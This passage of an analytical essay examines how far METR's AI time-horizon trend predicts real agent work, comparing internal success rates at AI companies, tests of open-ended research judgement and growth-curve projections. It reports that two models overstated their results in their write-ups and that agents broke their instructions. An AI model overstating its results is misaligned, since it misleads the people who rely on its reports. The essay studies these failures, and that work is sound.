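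None of the horizon estimates described here covers management, negotiation or care work. In some of this work, human time isn't a sensible measure of difficulty. A carer who sits with a patient overnight works eight hours whether the night is calm or difficult. A negotiation may take a week because the other side is slow to answer, and a manager can make a decision in minutes that turns out months later to be wrong. Researchers could still measure how well agents do these jobs, but they would need a different scale.

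Physical work is easier to time, but there are few estimates of time horizons for it. Kwa's rough figure for making coffee is one of them. Robot tests, including the one with a simulated humanoid, usually report only success rates. On RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in Anthropic's own tests, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Without human times for the tasks, we can't tell whether Fable 5.2 can do longer tasks or only performs short movements more reliably.

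### What similar growth at different levels implies

Results from the measured fields support the broad reading's claim that progress is widespread, as do the correlations between general capability scores. But the results contradict the stronger idea that an agent with a one-day software horizon can do a day of any kind of work. At four months per doubling, computer use is 21 to 27 months behind software. If a field's horizon doubles only every 17 months, its gap with software grows by a factor of 24 in two years.

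Many jobs combine several fields, and an agent can fail at them because of its weakest skill. Suppose a job requires two hours of programming and ten minutes of operating a graphical program. An agent starts with a horizon of two hours in programming and two minutes in operating graphical programs. The table assumes a slope of 0.6 for both skills and that success in one is independent of success in the other.

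| Case | Programming horizon | Computer-use horizon | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 hours | 2 minutes | 10% |
| After a year, both double every 4 months | 16 hours | 16 minutes | 52% |
| After a year, computer use doubles every 17 months | 16 hours | 3.3 minutes | 24% |

Similar growth rates therefore turn a job the agent almost always fails into one it completes half the time, but only if every skill the job needs keeps up. An accountant's assistant may also have to calm an angry customer, and nobody has measured how well agents do that or how fast they are improving at it. Even office work gives reason for caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, including the two with the highest general capability scores.

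## What agents achieve on real work inside AI companies

AI companies offer one of the best tests of METR's trend on real work. Their researchers give agents tasks all day, and much of that work is software, so if agents do much worse at work than their test horizons suggest, an unfamiliar field can't be the reason. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Agents succeeded at least twice as often in October as in March, but on much shorter tasks than METR's 27-hour horizon might suggest.

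### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI first used this approach in a report of 6 September with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). The tasks were requests that people in its research organisation had made to coding agents as part of their jobs. OpenAI counts infrastructure engineers and project managers as researchers, so the requests cover more than experiments. OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether the work had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed to do them.

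Unlike in METR's procedure, nobody timed a person on the tasks, and no program written in advance decided what counted as success. METR's agents also work without help until they submit an answer, while a researcher at OpenAI can step in and correct an agent. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

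Agents' success rate therefore depends heavily on whether successes with help are counted. In March, agents completed 13% of tasks of that length without help. If more than half of all successes involved help, agents must have completed more than another 13% with it. A researcher willing to correct an agent occasionally could have found it useful twice as often as one who needed it to work unaided. The unaided rate is the relevant one for judging general autonomy.

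In September, OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If, for example, a fifth of all tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded on 46% of the others, the success rate on all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The excluded tasks probably include many of the messier ones, since those are the hardest to judge.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the November figures don't simply extend the September ones.

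### Success rates from March to October

Agents' success rate without intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the same four figures from OpenAI's report.

Agents' success depended heavily on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers to users). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the second result a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because the 75% includes any tasks that agents completed with help.

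On a success curve with the slope of 0.6 used in the earlier examples, success falls from 79% to 25% over about four doublings of task length. If the two types of task were similarly long, the type of work mattered as much as a sixteenfold difference in length. Human time may also be a poor measure of how hard monitoring is, since watching a four-hour training run takes a person four hours even if nothing goes wrong.

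Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October, and OpenAI warns that this could explain part of the rise. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks throughout. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the delegated tasks to two-fifths, and inference makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved.

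The mix could also have shifted toward harder tasks. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of this effect, because a four-hour task that requires design decisions is probably harder than four hours of routine debugging. The rise could therefore overstate or understate how much the agents improved.

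Some of OpenAI's other evidence doesn't depend on an AI judge. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined. At least for troubleshooting, people apparently began getting answers from agents instead of colleagues.

Use of agents has also grown quickly. The median researcher's daily use was worth a little over $600 at OpenAI's public prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. These figures are weak evidence of how well the agents worked, because researchers may have switched to more expensive models, as OpenAI notes, and one researcher can run several agents at once on short tasks. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent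 said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. This suggests the agents were valuable, but they could still have needed supervision.

### Estimating horizons from OpenAI's figures

We can use METR's success curve to turn these results into rough time horizons. The estimate below is an illustration based on only two points per date, not a measurement by OpenAI or METR.

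The geometric midpoints of the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart, so the slope b is the difference between the two groups' log-odds of success, ln(P / (1 − P)). For March, the log-odds are −1.21 and −1.90, which gives a slope of 0.69. The 50% horizon is therefore about 1.74 doublings (1.21 / 0.69) below 2.8 hours, or 51 minutes.

An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. In March, the log-odds fell by 0.69 per doubling of task length, so the 80% horizon was about two doublings (1.39 / 0.69) below the 50% horizon, or a quarter of it, which is 13 minutes. In October, the log-odds were −0.16 and −0.62, a slope of only 0.46 per doubling. This gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

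On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The 80% result depends on the flatter slope in October, which depends on small differences between the two success rates. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and at 38% it would be less than 7 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.0 and 2.3 hours in either case.

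Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data favours a single slope for all agents. The table shows the results if March and October also share a slope of 0.58, the average of their separate slopes.

| Method | Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Separate slopes | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
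| Shared slope | 50% | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| Shared slope | 80% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The shared-slope curves come within 1.5 percentage points of all four success rates that OpenAI reported. Given the uncertainty about how OpenAI timed and judged the tasks, misses this small are no reason to reject the curves. The data are therefore consistent with both an 80% horizon that barely moved and one that quadrupled.

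Calculating an 80% horizon also means extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two groups. All four 80% horizons in the table fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that the time humans take on METR's tasks barely predicts how hard those tasks are for AI. Ord's half-life model would put the October figure at 49 to 72 minutes. Claims that agents at OpenAI are reliable for only a quarter of an hour, or that their reliability has stalled, depend mostly on the choice of curve.

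The estimates also help explain why companies' descriptions of the same agents can sound inconsistent. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October curves, extended to tasks that take a person 24 hours of work, give a success rate of 13% to 17% without help. Such an agent can complete some tasks that take several days, especially with a person directing it, but it will fail most of those it attempts alone.

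### How Google's and Anthropic's measures differ

The model card for Gemini 4 Argon also includes data on how Google's models perform on internal work. Naam uses these data to estimate an 80% horizon for Google's agents that is somewhat below OpenAI's. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that people remain involved, and it finds no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole. Agents could become much better at individual tasks without speeding up the whole process, if the work that people still do limits its pace.

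Anthropic's index measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic says Claude leads a task if Claude completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights each task by the time it would take a person.

Anthropic's standard for each task is looser than OpenAI's. If Claude did most of a day's work on a data pipeline but a researcher had to correct one mistaken assumption, Claude would have led the task by Anthropic's definition, while OpenAI would not count it as a success without intervention. In Anthropic's own example, Claude found out why a pipeline had failed, fixed it and checked the fix, but left the decision to deploy it to an engineer.

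Anthropic's measure is more demanding in another respect, because it covers all of the company's AI research work, including tasks that people never delegate. OpenAI's success rate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. An agent that succeeded on every task it received would score 100% by OpenAI's method, but only 10% on Anthropic's index if people gave it a tenth of the work.

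The index can't be converted into a time horizon, because Claude's share could grow through either more short tasks or longer ones. If tasks of under two hours made up half of all working hours, Claude could reach 26% by leading about half of that work and none of the longer tasks. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, but moderate rating errors couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. This rise supports the claim that agents are taking on more of the work, but it doesn't show how much of that work they could do alone.

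### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

Naam argues that results like these show that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong. He compares horizons at 80% success. He converts the ECI scores of the models the companies used into METR horizons, and these estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

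He also uses ECI scores to estimate the horizon of the best models on 1 September, again at 80% success, and gets 26.7 hours. This is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the worked example with separate slopes.

Critics object that the ECI may not be the right measure, which is a serious problem for the ratios of 133 and 177. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success for public models in November. METR has usually found horizons at 80% success to be four to six times shorter, which would make the longest about 4.5 to 7 hours. Naam's estimate for September is several times longer, so much of the gap comes from converting ECI scores.

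The objection weakens his main comparison much less. Even an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 7 hours is 22 to 34 times the 12 minutes he estimates for OpenAI. A large gap therefore remains without the ECI, though it still depends on the very uncertain 80% figure for OpenAI.

Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, but that would not affect the ratios of 33 and 41, because each compares a company's results with estimates for the models it was using, not for the best models in the world. Anthropic could also have a high horizon on its internal work while OpenAI and Google still had a large gap between tests and practice. Naam rightly asks Anthropic for figures on success without help, grouped by task length, which would show whether its own gap is smaller.

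Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a mistake, or to use data that no longer exist. METR checks its tasks and repairs or removes broken ones, so its agents face fewer impossible tasks. If a fifth of the tasks in OpenAI's October figures were impossible, agents would have succeeded on 57.5% of the feasible tasks of two to four hours and about 44% of the longer ones. With separate slopes, the 80% horizon on feasible tasks would then be 44 minutes instead of 16.

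That would reduce a 33-fold gap to about 12-fold. Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap at 80% success, but are unlikely to explain all of it unless they are very common. Real work also includes requests that nobody can fulfil, and an autonomous agent has to recognise them. An agent that reports missing data has done its job, unlike one that invents a result. A success rate that counts both as failures doesn't distinguish between them, although the difference matters to anyone who leaves the agent unsupervised.

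### A large gap in level, an uncertain gap in growth

At 50% success, where the estimates are more reliable, the gap is smaller. METR's longest horizon for public models is 27 hours, and the worked example gives 2.2 to 2.5 hours for OpenAI's delegated tasks. The ratio is 11 or 12, about a third of Naam's. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work would be about a year behind the horizon on METR's tests.

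Part of that gap may come from how the two organisations define human time. METR's task lengths are for someone new to the project, and in its small comparison contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. OpenAI describes its task lengths as the estimated time a human would take. If those estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, METR would rate the same tasks as several times longer. That difference could account for most of a twelvefold gap, though the ratio of contractor to maintainer time probably shrinks on longer tasks. A systematic error in METR's times might also widen or narrow the gap. ErnestScribbler estimates that such an error could change horizons by a factor of 2.3.

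Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the gap too. METR's tasks are self-contained, while a researcher's request may depend on a conversation the agent never saw. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents did worse on METR's costlier tasks, so a suite with more of them would give shorter horizons, closer to OpenAI's results.

Whatever the cause, METR's time horizons are a poor guide to how long a job an AI company can leave to an agent. If a manager at OpenAI took the 27-hour figure literally and gave agents tasks of three or four working days, the agents would fail most of them without help, even though OpenAI's work is close to METR's tasks and its staff know the agents well.

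The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the METR-based estimates or *AI 2027* would predict. The worked example with separate slopes gives a similar result, but with a shared slope, the 80% horizon doubles every 3.5 months. METR's trend has the same problem at high success rates, as the disputed 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

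Growth at 50% success is easier to compare. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's horizon would grow 3.8-fold in the seven months from March to October. OpenAI's grew 2.6-fold with separate slopes and about fourfold with a shared one, so the gap between the two horizons widened by about half in the first case and narrowed slightly in the second. In both cases, agents improved substantially on real work as well as on tests, assuming OpenAI's success rates reflect what agents can do. If researchers had learned to delegate mainly the tasks that agents do well, the true growth would be slower.

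These results support the broad reading more strongly on growth than on level. Agents at OpenAI improved at real tasks of both lengths, at roughly the pace METR's trend would predict for 50% success. Whether people can leave them alone for longer depends on the 80% horizon, and the most useful evidence on that would be success rates on delegated tasks of 15 minutes to an hour. For half-hour tasks, the fit with separate slopes predicts about 73% success in October and 63% in March, while the fit with a shared slope predicts about 79% and 54%. OpenAI could also reweight both months to the same mix of work, so that a growing share of monitoring tasks is not mistaken for progress on inference code.

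## Open-ended abilities that bounded tasks do not test

Researchers at OpenAI choose what their agents work on, just as METR chooses the goals of its tasks. Success rates in both settings therefore measure how well agents complete assignments, not whether they can choose good ones or notice three weeks in that an assignment no longer makes sense. An agent working for months without direction would have to do both. The few tests of these abilities are small, and agents do much worse on them than on engineering, though there are signs of improvement.

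### What fixed instructions and automatic scoring remove

Most of METR's tasks are bounded, meaning that each has fixed instructions, a clear end and a program that scores the result. They therefore leave at least six abilities untested.

The most obvious of these abilities is choosing what to work on, which METR's tasks do not test because METR chooses them. Suppose an agent completes half of its projects, but only one in ten of the projects it chooses is worth completing. Then only 5% of its projects end in useful work, and a longer time horizon could raise that share to 10% at most. An agent that was equally good at completing projects but always chose worthwhile ones would have the same horizon on METR's suite.

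Bounded tasks also don't test whether an agent can judge its progress without clear feedback. A researcher whose experiment gives a weak result has to decide whether the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small, and may not find out for months, while a programmer whose code crashes gets an error message. METR's scoring program checks the final answer, so an agent that stopped at the right moment by luck gets the same score as one that knew its work was good.

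The suite also cannot show whether an agent learns on the job over weeks. An employee three months into a job knows which data are unreliable and which colleague to ask, and does better work as a result. METR treats each run on a task as a separate attempt, so nothing an agent discovers in one run helps it in the next. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles do test learning, but over minutes.

Managing money and other resources matters little in most of METR's tasks. An agent running a shop would have to buy stock before it knew what would sell, and keep enough cash for the rent. METR limits how much time and text an agent can use, but an agent that passes a task gets the same score whether it used a tenth of its allowance or all of it.

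Bounded tasks do not test whether an agent can work with people, because the agent has nobody to question, persuade or answer to. A program can check a finished report, but it cannot check whether the client trusted the agent enough to mention the real problem.

Automatic scoring can even penalise noticing when a goal should change. If a manager asks for a faster version of a program that nobody uses any more, a good engineer points this out before starting. An engineer who did this would fail a test that measures the program's speed.

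### METR's tests of judgement

METR added judgement tasks to its November 2026 update. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and METR's staff scored the designs. Designing an evaluation requires deciding which ability is worth measuring and whether a result would mean anything. According to Faisal, every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar".

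Reports differ on how useful the designs were. Newsroom America writes that METR's employees considered none of them useful, while Faisal writes that none was good enough for METR to use. Both accounts seem hard to reconcile with a model that was above the bar, even borderline. The most likely explanation is that the bar is a minimum standard, lower than the one for a design METR would adopt. A design could be sound and still not be worth building. If so, Faisal's wording is safer. The best model went from clear failure to the edge of a pass within a year, but METR has not found a design it wants to use.

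In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The result matters outside philosophy because an agent that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one will have trouble reviewing its own plans. METR tested conceptual reasoning in Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and later in Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) with Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which comes from a dataset of rated arguments. Such a test is easier to repeat than the design task, since researchers can compare a model with existing ratings instead of reading its work each time. But people disagree about philosophical arguments, and beyond a certain point a higher score may only mean that a model has learned the raters' tastes.

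METR (2026) saw a similar contrast in June, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. On a separate open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By late September, METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

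Anthropic also reports this weakness in its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model that reached METR's borderline, describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which people, some of them experts, worked on hard scientific problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, nearly double the 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature of only shallow relevance and mistaking minor variations on existing work for new ideas, and said earlier models shared these faults.

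### Two tests of original AI research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written those papers graded the results as they would conference submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the kind of data fed into a model for tables has changed.

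Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

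The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Both papers scored at least as high on originality as on any other criterion. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, and each paper contained minor findings that interested them. The agents could think of promising approaches but were much worse at choosing experiments that would test those approaches properly and at drawing conclusions the evidence supported.

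Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. There was also no human attempt at the same question in six days to compare them with, and the original authors had worked for months. If such a paper takes one researcher three working months, or 501 hours, then even an agent with a 27-hour horizon has only a 7% chance of success on METR's success curve with the usual slope of 0.6. Two rejections are therefore what we would expect from METR's trend, and don't by themselves show that judgement lags behind the time horizon. The way the agents failed is better evidence of a lag, because they finished the engineering and still had money left.

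Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) measured success numerically rather than by a reviewer's opinion. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

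Vague grading is unlikely to explain the low scores, since experiments could measure the gain. However, Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so 2% may understate what the underlying model could do. Two newer models did better than either, but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about invention. Once the answer to a test of this kind is in the training data, researchers need a new discovery to test models on.

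### How agents fail over several days

The six-day runs are among the longest open-ended trials with detailed published records, and the logs record how the agents spent their time. The agent working on personas planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods. It saw some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on changed data rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work, and did not change course in the 110 hours left before the original deadline. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, said it was "a huge leap" to go from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility.

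Both agents rejected ideas after small tests on made-up or hand-picked data. If a small experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops each idea after one negative result will discard 70% of its good ideas, however fast it programs.

The agent also changed its goal badly. Giving up on a detector could have been the right decision, but the agent did so to match its failed experiments when it still had time to run better ones. Kirgis and colleagues accept that their instructions were partly to blame, because every agent had to submit a paper and none could report that it had failed.

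Feedback helped the agents less than one might expect. They could ask AI reviewers for comments, but their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and in their final reports they gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. The reviews listed both serious and trivial faults, and the agents gave the two about equal weight.

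The agents managed their money poorly, although all of them could check their remaining budgets at any time. The two Opus 4.8 runs ended with less than half of the $3,000 spent, and one agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the changed-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent everything in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had tried many hypotheses and started to scale up a promising one only when most of the money was gone.

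The Opus agents also lost track of their instructions. They acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length early on but later broke them, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit. Long runs make this more likely because the agent software has to summarise old material to make room for new, and the summary can omit a rule.

Some of these faults may come from the software rather than the model. A bug made the software restart one agent's session 14 times and the other's 5 times, and each restart erased some of the information the agent had. Kirgis and colleagues note that the two papers were about equally poor despite this difference, and that GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes in OpenAI's own agent software. The bug is therefore unlikely to explain all of the faults, though three runs can't rule out a large effect.

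Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games of a complex board game, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned. Agents rely on notes in place of lasting learning, and choosing what to write down takes judgement, so they may also struggle with jobs that last for months.

But agents can complete some long projects. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 built an iPhone app and released it without help. Building an app takes many decisions, but the agent can run the app and see whether it works. The contrast suggests that poor feedback hinders agents more than the length of a project does.

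### Whether long tasks already test these abilities

Supporters of the broad reading can reply that no sharp line separates bounded tasks from open-ended ones. A programmer with a 27-hour assignment decides which fault to look for first, when to give up on an approach, and whether a result looks suspicious. Stringing steps together, which METR considered a bigger problem for agents in 2025 than missing skills, requires many such decisions. Agents could not have gone from one-hour tasks to 27-hour tasks without getting better at making these decisions.

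This argument holds for small decisions whose effects soon become visible, but it is less convincing when nothing reveals a mistake. Suppose a project requires 20 decisions and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If it can't detect its mistakes, its chance of getting all 20 right is 12%. If it sees every mistake at once and gets one more try at each, again with a 90% chance, it reaches 82% with no better judgement. Most of METR's verifiable tasks are closer to the second case, and the research projects are closer to the first.

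Direct tests also show progress. Results on METR's evaluation-design test improved clearly over a year. Kirgis and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 reviewed the literature better and wrote more clearly when they let it reason at length than in earlier trials without reasoning, although it still made the same basic mistakes. They have not yet tested Opus 5 or Fable 5 but plan to.

Kirgis and colleagues mention two AI systems whose papers have passed peer review. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. A paper by Zochi entered the main proceedings of a leading language-technology conference, though people helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers. These successes show that AI systems can sometimes produce publishable work, but not how often. A developer who submitted 20 papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, would have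 an 88% chance of at least one success to announce. Peer review is also noisy. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

A stronger argument is that companies can train models in open-ended skills once someone finds a way to score them. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might provide the scores, because theirs recognised faults that the agents could not avoid. If a reviewer judged research reliably, its scores could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, and progress might be quick. But they say they can't tell whether their reviewers were reliable, since both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times. Such a reviewer would be useless for training, because the agent would get the same reward whatever it did. Testing AI reviewers on a mixture of strong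 and weak papers would show whether they can tell the difference.

How soon such training works probably depends on the ability. Companies could already train models to rate arguments, using people's ratings. Judging an evaluation design takes an expert's time, so examples are scarcer, but a company could pay for several thousand. Training models to learn a job over months or choose a research programme is harder, because feedback is slow and the outcome depends partly on luck. The acceleration that Epoch AI found, mostly in programming and mathematics, is consistent with this. Epoch AI did not find it on WeirdML V2, a test whose set-up recent training had not focused on, but had too little early data to be confident.

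Two verbal ratings a year apart can't show whether open-ended abilities are improving as fast as software skills. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on open-ended tasks to remain hard to establish because these tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

### Which missing abilities matter most

An agent can lack some abilities and still be left to work alone. A company can limit an agent's spending with ordinary software, for example by releasing a project's money in daily instalments, which would have prevented GPT-5.6 Sol from running out of money on the third day. Most jobs require working with people, so an agent that cannot do this is suited to far fewer of them, but it could still work independently on technical projects.

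The ability to choose what to work on matters most for the strongest claims about autonomy, such as that AI could run a research laboratory by itself. It matters less for more modest claims, because a person can choose a month-long project in an afternoon and then leave the agent to work on it without supervision, as they might with a contractor.

Judging progress is different because nobody can do it for the agent in advance. If an agent can't tell that an approach has failed, someone has to check its work throughout the project, and longer projects need more checks. The checks also require expertise. Nguyen saw at once that six failed attempts proved little, but only because he had spent months on the problem.

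The other abilities also depend on judging progress. An agent can learn from experience only if it can tell which attempts went well, and it can't know when to change a goal without knowing how far it is from reaching it. The Opus agents stopped with money left because they did not recognise that their papers needed much more work. A claim of general autonomy therefore depends above all on whether agents can judge their own work without a program to do it for them.

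Learning on the job is the next most important ability, at least for work that lasts for months. A manager who corrects an agent's mistake can't make the agent remember the correction when it's relevant six weeks later. If agents can't remember corrections this way, people will have to keep repeating them, no matter how long a task the agents can finish on METR's suite.

Researchers could test both abilities more directly. They could give agents a series of projects, some of which can't succeed, and reward them for stopping early on those and for carrying on with the rest. Running related projects one after another would show whether agents waste less time on the tenth than on the first. Human researchers working under the same limits would provide the comparison that Kirgis and colleagues lacked.

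## What can be extrapolated from the trend

Some forecasts of general autonomy extend METR's trend until horizons reach months or years, and assume that agents will by then also choose good projects and judge their own work. These forecasts need evidence that horizons will keep doubling, and separate evidence that an agent with a long enough horizon would be generally autonomous. The trend is reasonable evidence about horizons over the next year, but it can't by itself show what an agent with a months-long horizon could do.

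### Which curve fits the data

On its results page, METR compares three curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. A straight line adds the same number of hours to the horizon every year, an exponential multiplies the horizon by the same number every year, and a hyperbola reaches infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR also rejects the logistic curve, an S-curve that levels off, because METR has seen no sign of growth slowing.

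That is weak evidence against an S-curve, because growth on such a curve slows noticeably only when it gets near the ceiling:

growth rate = r × (1 − h / L)

Here h is the horizon, L is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. With a horizon of 27 hours and a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the growth rate is only 2.7% below r. METR warns that small differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

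The table compares four curves that all pass through 27 hours today. The two S-curves are drawn on the assumption that horizons doubled every 3.6 months while far below the ceiling. The figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Curve | Doubling time now | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 3.6 months | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |
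| Exponential | 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 3.7 months | 220 hours | 740 hours |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 200 hours | 4.2 months | 120 hours | 190 hours |

All four doubling times are within METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months, so its November estimate doesn't rule out any of these curves. The curves differ about threefold after one year and nearly 200-fold after two. On the fastest curve, the horizon becomes infinite after three years, because doubling times of 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 months and so on add up to 36 months.

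Later measurements give some evidence against the fastest curve. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* reached a horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes that August, and even Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of only an hour or two.

Doubling times also haven't kept getting shorter since 2024. GPT-4o, released in May of that year, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, so reaching 27 hours took roughly eight doublings. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the doubling time would have fallen by more than half. METR's estimate for models released since 2024 was 89 days on TH1.1, and its November 2026 estimate was about 110 days. The two estimates come from different task suites, but they fit a single increase in pace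 around 2024 better than continuous acceleration.

Some of that increase may come from the scale. In 2023 and 2024, horizons passed through the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, so growth would have looked faster even if models had improved steadily.

### METR's 200-hour projection

Kinniment and colleagues write that a simple continuation of the trend would reach 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks, in July 2027. Going from 27 hours to 200 takes log2(200/27), or 2.9, doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is about 10 months, with a range of 6 to 14 months across METR's interval. METR plots models by release date, not by the date of its report. Ten months before July 2027 is September 2026, and the range counted from then is March to November 2027.

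The interval doesn't account for the choice of starting year. The table shows the same projection using the doubling times in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), again starting from 27 hours in September 2026.

| Models used | Doubling time | Horizon of 200 hours | Horizon of 2,000 hours (about a working year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
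| Since 2024 | 89 days | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |

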